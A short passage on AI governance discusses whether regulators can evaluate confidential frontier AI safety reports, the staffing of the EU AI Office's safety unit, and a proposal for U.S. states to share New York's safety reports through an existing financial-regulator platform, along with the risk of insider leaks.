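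Confidential reports are useful only if the officials who receive them can tell a strong control from a weak one. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, but warned that it would struggle to hire them at normal government pay. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let states with few specialists benefit from New York's, but an insider could leak the reports from any additional office that holds them.
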